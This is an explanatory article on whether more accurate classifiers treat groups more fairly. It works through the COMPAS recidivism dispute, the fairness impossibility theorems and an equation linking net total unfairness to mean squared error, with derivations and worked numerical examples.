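# Does a more accurate classifier treat groups more or less unfairly overall?

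## Accuracy, group fairness metrics and why the metrics conflict

A classifier is a rule that predicts a yes-or-no fact about a person from other facts about that person. Banks use classifiers to predict who will default on a loan, and some American courts use them to predict which defendants will commit another crime. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether classifiers treat groups differently, for instance Black and white defendants, or men and women. They measure this in several ways, and a classifier that looks fair on one measure often looks unfair on another.

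A provisional answer is that as a classifier becomes more accurate, its net total unfairness shrinks under certain important conditions, though individual gaps between groups can still grow. Net total unfairness is a weighted sum of these gaps in which gaps in opposite directions cancel, whereas absolute total unfairness is a weighted sum in which they do not. The answer rests on an equation relating net total unfairness to prediction error, which Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derived in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*.

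### Scores, predictions and accuracy

Most classifiers work in two steps. A model gives each person a score Z, the predicted probability that the outcome is true (Y = 1). Someone then picks a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a positive prediction. A positive prediction can be bad news for the person, as in a criminal court, where it means high risk. It is a true positive if the outcome turns out to be true and a false positive if it does not. A negative prediction is a true negative if the outcome turns out to be false and a false negative if it turns out to be true.

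The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American news organisation, treated a score of 5 or more as a positive prediction and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
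|---|---|---|
| True positives (high score, reoffended) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives (high score, did not reoffend) | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives (low score, reoffended) | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives (low score, did not reoffend) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
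| Share with a positive prediction | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Percent correct | 63.8% | 67.0% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who got a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who got a low one. The positive predictive value is the share of high scorers who reoffended. Much of the argument about COMPAS is about the difference between the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. For Black defendants, both depend on the 805 false positives, but the false positive rate is a share of everyone who did not reoffend, while the positive predictive value is a share of everyone with a high score.

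The base rates and predictive values in the table are probably too high. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the error rates or percent correct.

"Accuracy" also has two meanings. Percent correct is the share of yes/no predictions that are right. Mean squared error, or the Brier score, is the average of (Y − Z)², and lower is better. For a person with a score of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 if they reoffend and 0.49 if they do not. Giving all 6,150 defendants in the table the overall base rate, 47%, as a score produces a mean squared error of 0.249. Giving 62% to everyone with a high COMPAS score and 32% to everyone else (the rates at which the two sets of people reoffended) lowers it to 0.226, which is not a large improvement.

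A model can improve on mean squared error while getting worse on percent correct. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a reoffender's score from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the mean squared error a lot but doesn't change the percent correct. Lowering another reoffender's score from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the error only slightly but turns a right prediction into a wrong one. Together, the two changes lower both the mean squared error and the percent correct.

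### What the group metrics compare

A score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define this strictly, so that among the members of each group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% should turn out positive. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that the percentage be the same in both groups, even if it differs from the score. The two definitions agree if the score has global calibration, meaning that the average outcome among all people with score z is z. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in average outcome among people with the same score. For yes/no predictions, the nearest equivalent is a difference in positive predictive value, and researchers call equality on that measure predictive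 parity. If there is a calibration gap, a defendant could object that people in their group reoffend less often than others with the same score, but the judge treats the scores as equal.

Calibration within groups guarantees rather little on its own. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant without getting caught. In both groups 20% would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The official uses facts such as prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores those facts for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet only Black defendants are detained. The scheme works because the official predicts less accurately for white defendants than the available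 information allows.

Balance compares people with the same outcome instead of people with the same score. Balance for the positive class holds if people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not reoffend. The balance gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. For yes/no predictions, the equivalent is the error-rate gap, the difference between groups in false positive rate or false negative rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "equalized odds" for when neither error rate differs between groups. A person who did not reoffend could complain that non-reoffenders in their group get higher scores on average than non-reoffenders in the other group.

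Scholars disagree about whether an error-rate gap is unfair in itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that good risk estimates should be expected to produce such gaps when groups have different distributions of risk. If a larger share of one group is above the threshold, then a larger share of its members who would not have reoffended is usually above it too. On their view, equalizing the rates often means flagging some low-risk people in one group and passing over some high-risk people in the other. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but is a good reason to suspect unfairness. She adds that making algorithms more accurate overall would lessen the problem.

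The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share who receive a positive prediction, whatever their true outcomes. It measures the complaint that a tool flags one group more often than another. In the table the gap is 24 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues, who call equal selection rates demographic parity, give two reasons to doubt this metric. First, a lender could achieve parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, even a perfect predictor violates parity whenever base rates differ. With perfect prediction, COMPAS would have flagged 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, which still leaves a gap of 12 points.

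All of these complaints are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry also covers non-comparative complaints, which concern whether a person is treated as she should be, regardless of how others fare. A defendant jailed because of a false positive has such a complaint even if the same mistake is equally common in every group. Group metrics don't measure this kind of unfairness, and it is a reason to want accurate predictions independent of any gaps between groups.

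### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, mainly citing differences in its error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. According to Chouldechova, the company based its case on predictive parity, meaning that defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups (63% and 59% in ProPublica's own counts). Other critics argued similarly from calibration, and the data support them fairly well. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

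ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing how the test looks to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly marks as future criminals. This seems like a fair description of the disagreement, because both sides had calculated correctly but were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a high-scoring defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway.

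### The impossibility theorems

Could Northpointe have built a tool that satisfied both sides? Chouldechova showed that, for yes/no predictions, the answer depends on the base rates. Within any group with base rate p,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

This equation follows from the definitions of its terms and can be read from right to left. For each person who reoffends, there are (1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives per reoffender. Multiplying that by p/(1 − p), the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, gives the number of false positives per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate. In the table, the product is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

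Suppose Northpointe had made the PPV exactly 61% and the FNR exactly 37% in both groups. The false positive rates would still have been about 43% and 26%, because the base rates differ. Equalising the false positive rates would require letting the PPV or the FNR differ. Moving the threshold does not remove this conflict if predictive parity still holds at the new threshold. Chouldechova found large error-rate gaps even at a much higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

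Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for scores. A score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class all at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people in the positive class and x the average score of people in the negative class. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

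$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

For each group, the possible pairs (x, y) lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. All of these lines pass through x = 0, y = 1, where everyone in the positive class has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If two groups have different base rates, their lines have different slopes and meet only at that point.

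*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a stronger version that includes selection rates and compares whole distributions of scores, not just averages. When base rates differ and scores have the same distribution in both groups, a given score cannot always correspond to the same outcome rate in both. If the distributions also match among people with the same outcome, the score carries no information about the outcome.

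When groups have equal base rates, a classifier can satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but it does not necessarily do so. The easy way to satisfy them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Corbett-Davies and colleagues construct two populations with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one, and a single threshold still produces different false positive rates. Base rates may also not be fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier.

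Perfect prediction is the more interesting exception because it suggests that accuracy matters. But nobody predicts crime or loan default perfectly, and the theorem concerns only perfect prediction itself, though approximate versions exist. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) found many models that nearly satisfy several metrics at once. The equation for x gives some indication of what happens as prediction improves. Suppose that scores are calibrated within both groups and that reoffenders have the same average score y in both. With the base rates in the table, the balance gap among non-reoffenders is then about 0.41 × (1 − y), which is 0.16 if y is 0.6 and 0.08 if y is 0.8. So if two of the three conditions continue to hold, better prediction shrinks the remaining gap. In practice, nothing guarantees that they will. A new model might lose some calibration,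 or separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders much better in one group than in the other, and the theorem does not rule out a gap that widens for a while before it closes.

### Two questions about accuracy and fairness

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, describe the usual set-up for the "fairness–accuracy trade-off", in which a designer looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the error-rate gap. The trade-off is the accuracy that the designer loses by imposing the constraint. The term is common in this field, but it mostly refers to a different question from how better prediction affects the gaps.

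Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. They trained their own model on the Broward County data to predict violent crime and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. They compared the rule that prevents the most violent crime with the best rule under each of several fairness constraints. Requiring equal false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants, and requiring equal selection rates led to 9% more. Without any constraint, however, the court would have detained 32% of the Black defendants who went on to commit no violent crime, against 14% of the white ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which correcting the disparity lowers percent correct from 75.1% to 72.9%. It also lowers the PPV in the group with the lower base rate from 68.5% to 53.9%,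 so a high-risk label is wrong more often in that group than in the other.

Losses like these are almost guaranteed. The best rule from a restricted list cannot beat the best from the full list, so any binding constraint lowers performance by the designer's own measure, whether or not the constraint concerns fairness. But we can infer almost nothing from this about what happens when nobody imposes a constraint and the model itself improves, for example because a court collects better data.

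The literature is mixed on whether more accurate classifiers treat groups more fairly. Hardt and colleagues remark that equalized odds is easier to achieve with a more accurate predictor. Smith and colleagues, who study American property tax assessments, found in simulations that accuracy gains and fairness gains from extra property features coincided more than 99% of the time. They predict sale prices and are mainly concerned with over-taxation of cheap homes, so their setting is quite different from the COMPAS case. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved what sounds like the opposite of these findings, that a learned score violates equalized odds and equal selection rates more strongly as its excess risk falls.

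These results can be reconciled by separating two ways a model can become more accurate. It can make better use of the features it already has, or it can get features that carry more information. Better use of the same features reduces excess risk, which is the amount by which a score does worse than the best possible score from those features. Even that best score will normally make errors and, if base rates differ, have gaps. Moving from there towards perfect prediction, where the calibration and balance gaps disappear, requires more informative features.

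## The equation that ties total unfairness to prediction error

For a score that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, Elzayn and Goldin proved that

$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\mathrm{MSE}\times\big[P(G=1\mid Y=1)-P(G=1\mid Y=0)\big]$$

The left side is net total unfairness, the sum of the weighted balance gaps (δ_B) and the weighted calibration gaps (δ_C). On the right, MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and the bracket is group 1's share of the people for whom the outcome is true minus its share of those for whom it is false. In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants were 66% of the people who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, so the bracket is about 0.12.

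The bracket depends only on who is in the population and what they went on to do, not on the model. A better model lowers the MSE, and the net total falls in the same proportion. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget" because all scores with the same MSE have the same net total, though it can be divided differently among their gaps.

The equation's only assumption about the score is global calibration. It holds for any kind of model, whether or not group membership is a feature.

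### The gaps and their weights

There is one calibration gap for each score z and one balance gap for each outcome y:

$$\delta_C(z)=E[Y\mid Z=z,\,G=1]-E[Y\mid Z=z,\,G=0]$$

$$\delta_B(y)=E[Z\mid Y=y,\,G=1]-E[Z\mid Y=y,\,G=0]$$

Here E means "the average of", and the conditions after the bar pick out the people to average over. Most earlier work asked only whether these gaps were exactly zero. Elzayn and Goldin argue that the worries behind them come in degrees: if it is bad for one group's scores to mean something different from another's, it is worse when the difference is larger. So they add the gaps up, and each gap gets a weight:

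$$\omega_Z(z)=P(Z=z)\,\mathrm{Var}(G\mid Z=z),\qquad \omega_Y(y)=P(Y=y)\,\mathrm{Var}(G\mid Y=y)$$

The first factor is how common the score or outcome is. The second is how mixed the groups are there. If group 1 makes up a share s of the people with score z, the variance of G among them is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the groups are equally represented and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. Take a score that 10% of people receive. With an even mix of groups its weight is 0.025, but if 95% of those people belong to one group its weight is only about 0.005. The two sums are then

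$$\delta_C=\sum_z \delta_C(z)\,\omega_Z(z),\qquad \delta_B=\sum_y \delta_B(y)\,\omega_Y(y)$$

The weights come from the algebra of the proof, not from a view about fairness. It makes some sense to give little weight to a gap that affects few people, but one odd effect is that small groups produce small totals. If base rates differ by 20 percentage points, the largest possible total is 0.05 when the groups are the same size, but about 0.004 when one of them is 2% of the population. Members of the smaller group may have just as much to complain about.

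The signs of the gaps are also easy to misread. If Black defendants are group 1 in the COMPAS data, the balance gaps are positive because Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome. This disadvantages Black defendants. The calibration gaps are also positive, because Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same kind of score. If anything, this disadvantages white defendants. The two kinds of gap add up in the total even though they disadvantage different groups, so a large net total does not mean that a classifier strongly favours one group.

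### Deriving the equation

The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, defined as Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B]. It takes a simple form when one of the quantities is group membership, which is always 0 or 1. Suppose group 1 makes up a share q of some set of people, and the average of Y is μ₁ in group 1 and μ₀ in group 0. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)=q\mu_1-q\big(q\mu_1+(1-q)\mu_0\big)=q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

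This is the variance of G times the difference between the groups' averages. Among people with score z, it is Var(G | Z = z) × δ_C(z). Multiplying by P(Z = z) and adding up over all the scores gives exactly the weighted sum defined above. The same argument works for balance, so

$$\delta_C=E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G\mid Z)],\qquad \delta_B=E[\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G\mid Y)]$$

δ_C is the association between group and outcome among people with the same score. δ_B is the association between group and score among people with the same outcome.

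The proof also needs the law of total covariance. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both. If a teacher sorts the children by age, the association nearly vanishes within each age but remains between ages. The law states that these two parts always add up to the whole. For any way C of sorting people,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B\mid C)]+\mathrm{Cov}(E[A\mid C],\,E[B\mid C])$$

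First, sort people by score and apply the law to outcome and group:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)=\delta_C+\mathrm{Cov}(E[Y\mid Z],\,E[G\mid Z])$$

Under global calibration, E[Y | Z] is just Z. The last term becomes Cov(Z, E[G | Z]). This equals Cov(Z, G), because people with the same score have no variation in Z and so contribute no covariance of their own. The result is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)=\delta_C+\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G)$$

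δ_C measures how much of the difference in base rates between the groups is missing from their average scores. If base rates differ by 20 points but average scores differ by only 10, the other 10 points appear as calibration gaps.

Next, sort people by outcome and apply the law to score and group:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G)=\delta_B+\mathrm{Cov}(E[Z\mid Y],\,E[G\mid Y])$$

Substitute this into the previous line. By the same reasoning as before, Cov(Y, G) equals Cov(Y, E[G | Y]), so the terms rearrange to

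$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y-E[Z\mid Y],\;E[G\mid Y]\big)$$

The first quantity in this covariance is the average prediction error among people with a given outcome, and the second is group 1's share of those people. The total is large when group 1 is concentrated at the outcomes that the model underestimates most.

Nothing so far requires a yes-or-no outcome. If Y can only be 0 or 1, however, everything in the last equation is a straight-line function of Y. Call the bracket from the start of the section D, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Moving from Y = 0 to Y = 1 raises E[G | Y] by D and raises the average error by 1 − (m₁ − m₀). The covariance of two straight-line functions of Y is the product of their slopes times the variance of Y:

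$$\delta_B+\delta_C=D\times\mathrm{Var}(Y)\times\big[1-(m_1-m_0)\big]$$

The formula for covariance with a 0-or-1 quantity also gives Cov(Z, Y) = Var(Y)(m₁ − m₀). Under global calibration, Cov(Z, Y) equals Var(Z), again because E[Y | Z] = Z. The right side is therefore D × [Var(Y) − Var(Z)].

All that remains is to show that Var(Y) − Var(Z) is the mean squared error. With global calibration, Y − Z averages zero, so

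$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

This completes the proof. The last line also implies that, of two globally calibrated scores for the same people, the more accurate one varies more from person to person.

The derivation uses global calibration twice, first to replace E[Y | Z] with Z in the first sorting and then to replace Cov(Y, Z) with Var(Z). It uses the fact that the outcome is yes-or-no only in the final steps. If the outcome can take more than two values, total unfairness is no longer a fixed multiple of the MSE.

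### The impossibility theorem as a special case

Suppose a score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. A score that is calibrated within each group is also calibrated globally, so the equation applies. Every gap is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero, which requires one of the two exceptions in their theorem. Either the MSE is zero, which means prediction is perfect, or D is zero, which happens only when base rates are equal.

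Unlike the theorem, the equation also covers scores whose gaps are not zero but offset one another. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the right side is not zero, so the gaps can never offset one another completely.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version too. If the three conditions hold to within a small margin ε, then prediction must be nearly perfect or base rates nearly equal, where "nearly" means within some f(ε) that shrinks to zero along with ε. The equation makes it possible to put a number on this. Cov(Y, G) equals both Var(Y) × D and Var(G) × Δp, where Δp is the base-rate gap, so the equation can also take the form

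$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\mathrm{Var}(G)\times\Delta p\times\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in outcomes that the score does not explain. It is 1 when everyone gets the same score and 0 when prediction is perfect.

Now suppose that no calibration or balance gap is larger than ε. The weights on the calibration gaps add up to at most Var(G), and so do the weights on the balance gaps, so the total is at most 2ε × Var(G). It follows that

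$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,|\Delta p|\times\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The largest gap is therefore at least half the base-rate gap times the share of variation the score doesn't explain. If base rates differ by 20 points and the score explains a quarter of the variation, at least one gap must be 7.5 points or more. Better prediction lowers this minimum, but the largest gap can still be above it.

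### The version for yes/no classifiers

A yes/no classifier has no scores, but it is easy to give it some. Everyone with a positive prediction gets the rate at which such people turn out positive, which is the overall PPV. Everyone with a negative prediction gets the overall false omission rate (FOR), the share of people with a negative prediction for whom the outcome is true. This derived score has global calibration by construction, so the equation holds for every yes/no classifier without further assumptions. Elzayn and Goldin show that the two sums become

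$$\delta_C=\omega_{\hat Y}(1)\,\Delta PPV+\omega_{\hat Y}(0)\,\Delta FOR$$

$$\delta_B=(PPV-FOR)\,\big[\omega_Y(1)\,\Delta TPR+\omega_Y(0)\,\Delta FPR\big]$$

Ŷ is the prediction, TPR is the true positive rate (1 − FNR), and Δ is the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. The weights have the same form as before, with the prediction in place of the score. The factor PPV − FOR appears because a positive prediction raises a person's derived score by that amount. If the factor is 0.5, an error-rate gap of 10 points produces a balance gap of 5 points.

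Consider a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 members each. Its figures, like the others in the rest of this section, were calculated for this reference.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |
| True positives | 400 | 210 |
| False positives | 150 | 140 |
| False negatives | 100 | 90 |
| True negatives | 350 | 560 |
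| PPV | 72.7% | 60.0% |
| False omission rate | 22.2% | 13.8% |

Altogether 900 people have a positive prediction and 610 of them turn out positive, so their derived score is 0.678. Of the 1,100 people with a negative prediction, 190 turn out positive, so theirs is 0.173. The MSE of the derived score is

$$0.45\times0.678\times0.322+0.55\times0.173\times0.827=0.177$$

Group 1 has 500 of the 800 positives (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 negatives (41.7%), so the bracket is 0.208. The right side of the equation is 0.177 × 0.208 = 0.0368. The left side is the sum of four contributions:

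| Gap | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, positive predictions (PPV) | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.0136 |
| Calibration, negative predictions (FOR) | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.0111 |
| Balance, positive class | 0.051 | 0.094 | 0.0047 |
| Balance, negative class | 0.051 | 0.146 | 0.0074 |
| Total | | | 0.0368 |

Calibration gaps account for 0.0247 of the total and balance gaps for 0.0121. These numbers look tiny because the weights are small. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights gives an average gap of 7.7 percentage points.

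The same calculation works for ProPublica's COMPAS counts. The MSE is 0.226 and the bracket is 0.116, so the net total is 0.0263, with 0.0116 from calibration gaps and 0.0147 from balance gaps. Giving every defendant the overall base rate as a score would raise the MSE to 0.249 and the net total to 0.0289. By this measure, COMPAS is only 9% less unfair than that uninformative score, because it explains only 9% of the variation in who reoffends.

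Northpointe could have done little to shrink the largest gap without predicting better. With these base rates and this MSE, at least one calibration or balance gap has to be 5.5 points or more, and the four actual gaps, measured in derived scores, range from 3.8 to 6.4 points. The company could have reduced the error-rate gaps that ProPublica complained about, but at the same MSE the gaps in predictive values would have had to grow.

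### Why percent correct is the wrong yardstick

Accuracy in the equation means low mean squared error, and a classifier with a higher percent correct can have a larger net total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. One classifier flags 200 people, including 90 of the 100 who have it, and another flags nobody.

| | Flags 200 people | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 110 | 0 |
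| False negatives | 10 | 100 |
| Percent correct | 88% | 90% |
| MSE of the derived score | 0.059 | 0.090 |
| Net total if the bracket is 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

The classifier that flags nobody is right more often, but its net total is about 50% larger. The ratio of the two totals is the same for any nonzero bracket, whichever group the flagged people belong to.

The rule that treats everyone identically has the higher total unfairness, even though it is perfectly fair on several metrics. Both groups have a false positive rate of 0%, a false negative rate of 100% and a selection rate of 0%. Its whole total comes from the false omission rate, because people with a negative prediction have a higher risk of disease in one group than in the other. The classifier does nothing to separate the people at higher risk from the rest. Someone who cares only about error rates or selection rates could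 reasonably reject the total as a measure here.

Percent correct and mean squared error differ because they weigh false positives and false negatives differently. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) assign a loss of c to a false positive and 1 − c to a false negative. Percent correct amounts to setting c at one half, so that missing a case of disease is as bad as a false alarm. Mean squared error, here called the Brier score, is, up to a constant factor, the average loss over all values of c from 0 to 1, assuming that the decision-maker picks the best threshold for each.

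In the disease example, flagging the 200 people does less harm than flagging nobody whenever c is below 0.45, meaning that a false alarm is less than about 82% as bad as a missed case. When c is higher, a doctor can ignore the flags and do as well as the classifier that flags nobody. The flags therefore never leave the doctor worse off, and for many values of c they help a lot. This benefit is reflected in MSE but not in percent correct.

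Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They call a measure proper if, in expectation, no model can beat the one with the correct probabilities. The Brier score is proper, but percent correct is not at most of the thresholds doctors use. One of their examples is a model for ovarian tumours with a recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour that surgeons remove. A woman with a 20% risk is above this threshold, but her tumour is probably benign, so a model that wrongly put her risk at 5% would tend to have a higher percent correct.

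This matters when reading the literature because researchers mostly report percent correct. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Percent correct was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and FAccT, a leading algorithmic fairness conference. Its share was more than 50% at each, while the Brier score's was below 15%. If a paper finds larger gaps in a model with a higher percent correct, that model may not have a lower MSE, and the finding bears on Elzayn and Goldin's equation only if it does.

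### What a lower mean squared error guarantees

If two globally calibrated scores cover the same people, groups and outcome labels, their net totals are exactly proportional to their MSEs, so a score with a 10% lower MSE has a net total 10% closer to zero. This needs no experiment to confirm it. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in this setting, which is reasonable as long as "fairness" means the net total.

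If the groups have equal base rates, the bracket is zero, so every globally calibrated score has a net total of zero, however accurate it is. A score can still treat the groups unfairly when its net total is zero. The scheme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagined for detaining only Black defendants has a net total of zero because its two balance gaps cancel.

Comparisons across populations don't work either. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) points out that a constant guess at the base rate p has an expected Brier score of p − p², which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.09 at 10%. The constant guess at 10% flags nobody and is useless, yet its MSE is about half that of the classifier in the two-group example (0.090 against 0.177). The bracket also changes between populations, so a drop in the net total after a court starts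 using a tool in a new county might have nothing to do with the tool.

Hoessly also shows that even a model that predicts everyone's true risk exactly normally has an MSE above zero, since a person with a 30% risk either reoffends or doesn't. If everyone's true risk is 50%, the lowest possible expected MSE is 0.25. If half the people are certain to reoffend and half are certain not to, it is 0, although the base rate is still 50%. A large net total may therefore just mean that the outcome is hard to predict from the information available at the time, and is not evidence that the model was badly built. Hoessly warns that a low Brier score does not show that a model is calibrated, so anyone applying the equation has to check global calibration separately.

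The selection-rate gap is not part of the net total at all. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, derived an earlier exact relationship that does include it, together with equalized odds and predictive parity, in the language of information theory. Smola and Smola have a simpler one. For yes/no predictions about groups a and b, with base rates p_a and p_b, it becomes

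$$\text{selection-rate gap}=p_a\,\Delta TPR+(1-p_a)\,\Delta FPR+(p_a-p_b)(TPR_b-FPR_b)$$

The last factor, TPR − FPR, measures how well the classifier separates positives from negatives in group b. Smola and Smola call this its predictive signal. In the two-group example, 10 points of the 20-point selection-rate gap (55% against 35%) come from differences in error rates, and the other 10 come from the base-rate gap times the signal.

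By contrast, better prediction tends to widen the gap in selection rates. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the classifier has the same error rates for both. The selection-rate gap is 10 points if the classifier's signal is 0.5 and 20 points if it is perfect. Smola and Smola prove more generally that the selection-rate gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps is at least the base-rate gap times the signal, so this minimum rises as the classifier improves. Greater accuracy therefore makes it harder to satisfy someone who thinks a fair classifier should flag groups at equal rates, even while it shrinks Elzayn and Goldin's total.

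## How the separate gaps can grow while the total falls

The net total in Elzayn and Goldin's equation is a sum of positive and negative numbers, so it can fall either because the gaps shrink or because they grow in opposite directions and cancel more of one another. The groups' treatment becomes more alike only if the gaps shrink.

Absolute total unfairness adds the same weighted gaps without their signs, and it can never be smaller than the net total:

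$$\sum_y|\delta_B(y)|\,\omega_Y(y)+\sum_z|\delta_C(z)|\,\omega_Z(z)\;\ge\;|\delta_B+\delta_C|=\mathrm{MSE}\times|D|$$

D is again group 1's share of the people for whom the outcome is true minus its share of those for whom it is false. The two totals are equal when all the gaps have the same sign, as in ProPublica's COMPAS counts, where both are 0.026. Otherwise the absolute total is larger, sometimes by a lot. A lower MSE reduces the smallest value the absolute total can take, but the actual value can still go up.

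### Balance gaps and each group's own error

If a score is calibrated within each group, its calibration gaps are zero and the net total consists entirely of balance gaps. Simple formulas then show what each balance gap depends on. In these formulas, μ_g is the base rate of group g, and B_g is its Brier score, the mean squared error among its members. All averages below are within group g.

As in the derivation of the main equation, calibration implies that the average of YZ equals the average of Z². The average of Z is μ_g and Y² is the same as Y, so

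$$B_g=E[Y]-2E[YZ]+E[Z^2]=\mu_g-E[Z^2]$$

Now add up the scores of everyone in the negative class and divide by the size of the group. The result is E[Z(1 − Y)] = E[Z] − E[YZ] = μ_g − E[Z²], which is B_g again. The same is true of the amounts by which scores in the positive class fall short of 1, since E[(1 − Z)Y] is also μ_g − E[Z²]. Dividing by the share of the group in each class gives

$$\text{average score, negative class}=\frac{B_g}{1-\mu_g},\qquad \text{average shortfall, positive class}=\frac{B_g}{\mu_g}$$

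For example, if a group has a base rate of 50% and a Brier score of 0.2, its non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.4 and its reoffenders 0.6.

It helps to rewrite these formulas using u_g, the share of the variation in outcomes within group g that the score does not explain. This is B_g divided by μ_g(1 − μ_g). The average score in the negative class becomes μ_g u_g, the average shortfall in the positive class becomes (1 − μ_g)u_g, and the balance gaps are

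$$\delta_B(0)=\mu_1u_1-\mu_0u_0,\qquad \delta_B(1)=(1-\mu_0)u_0-(1-\mu_1)u_1$$

Non-reoffenders in one group can have higher scores because their group has a higher base rate, because the model predicts their group less well, or both. Each gap is a difference between two terms, so it grows if better prediction shrinks only the term being subtracted.

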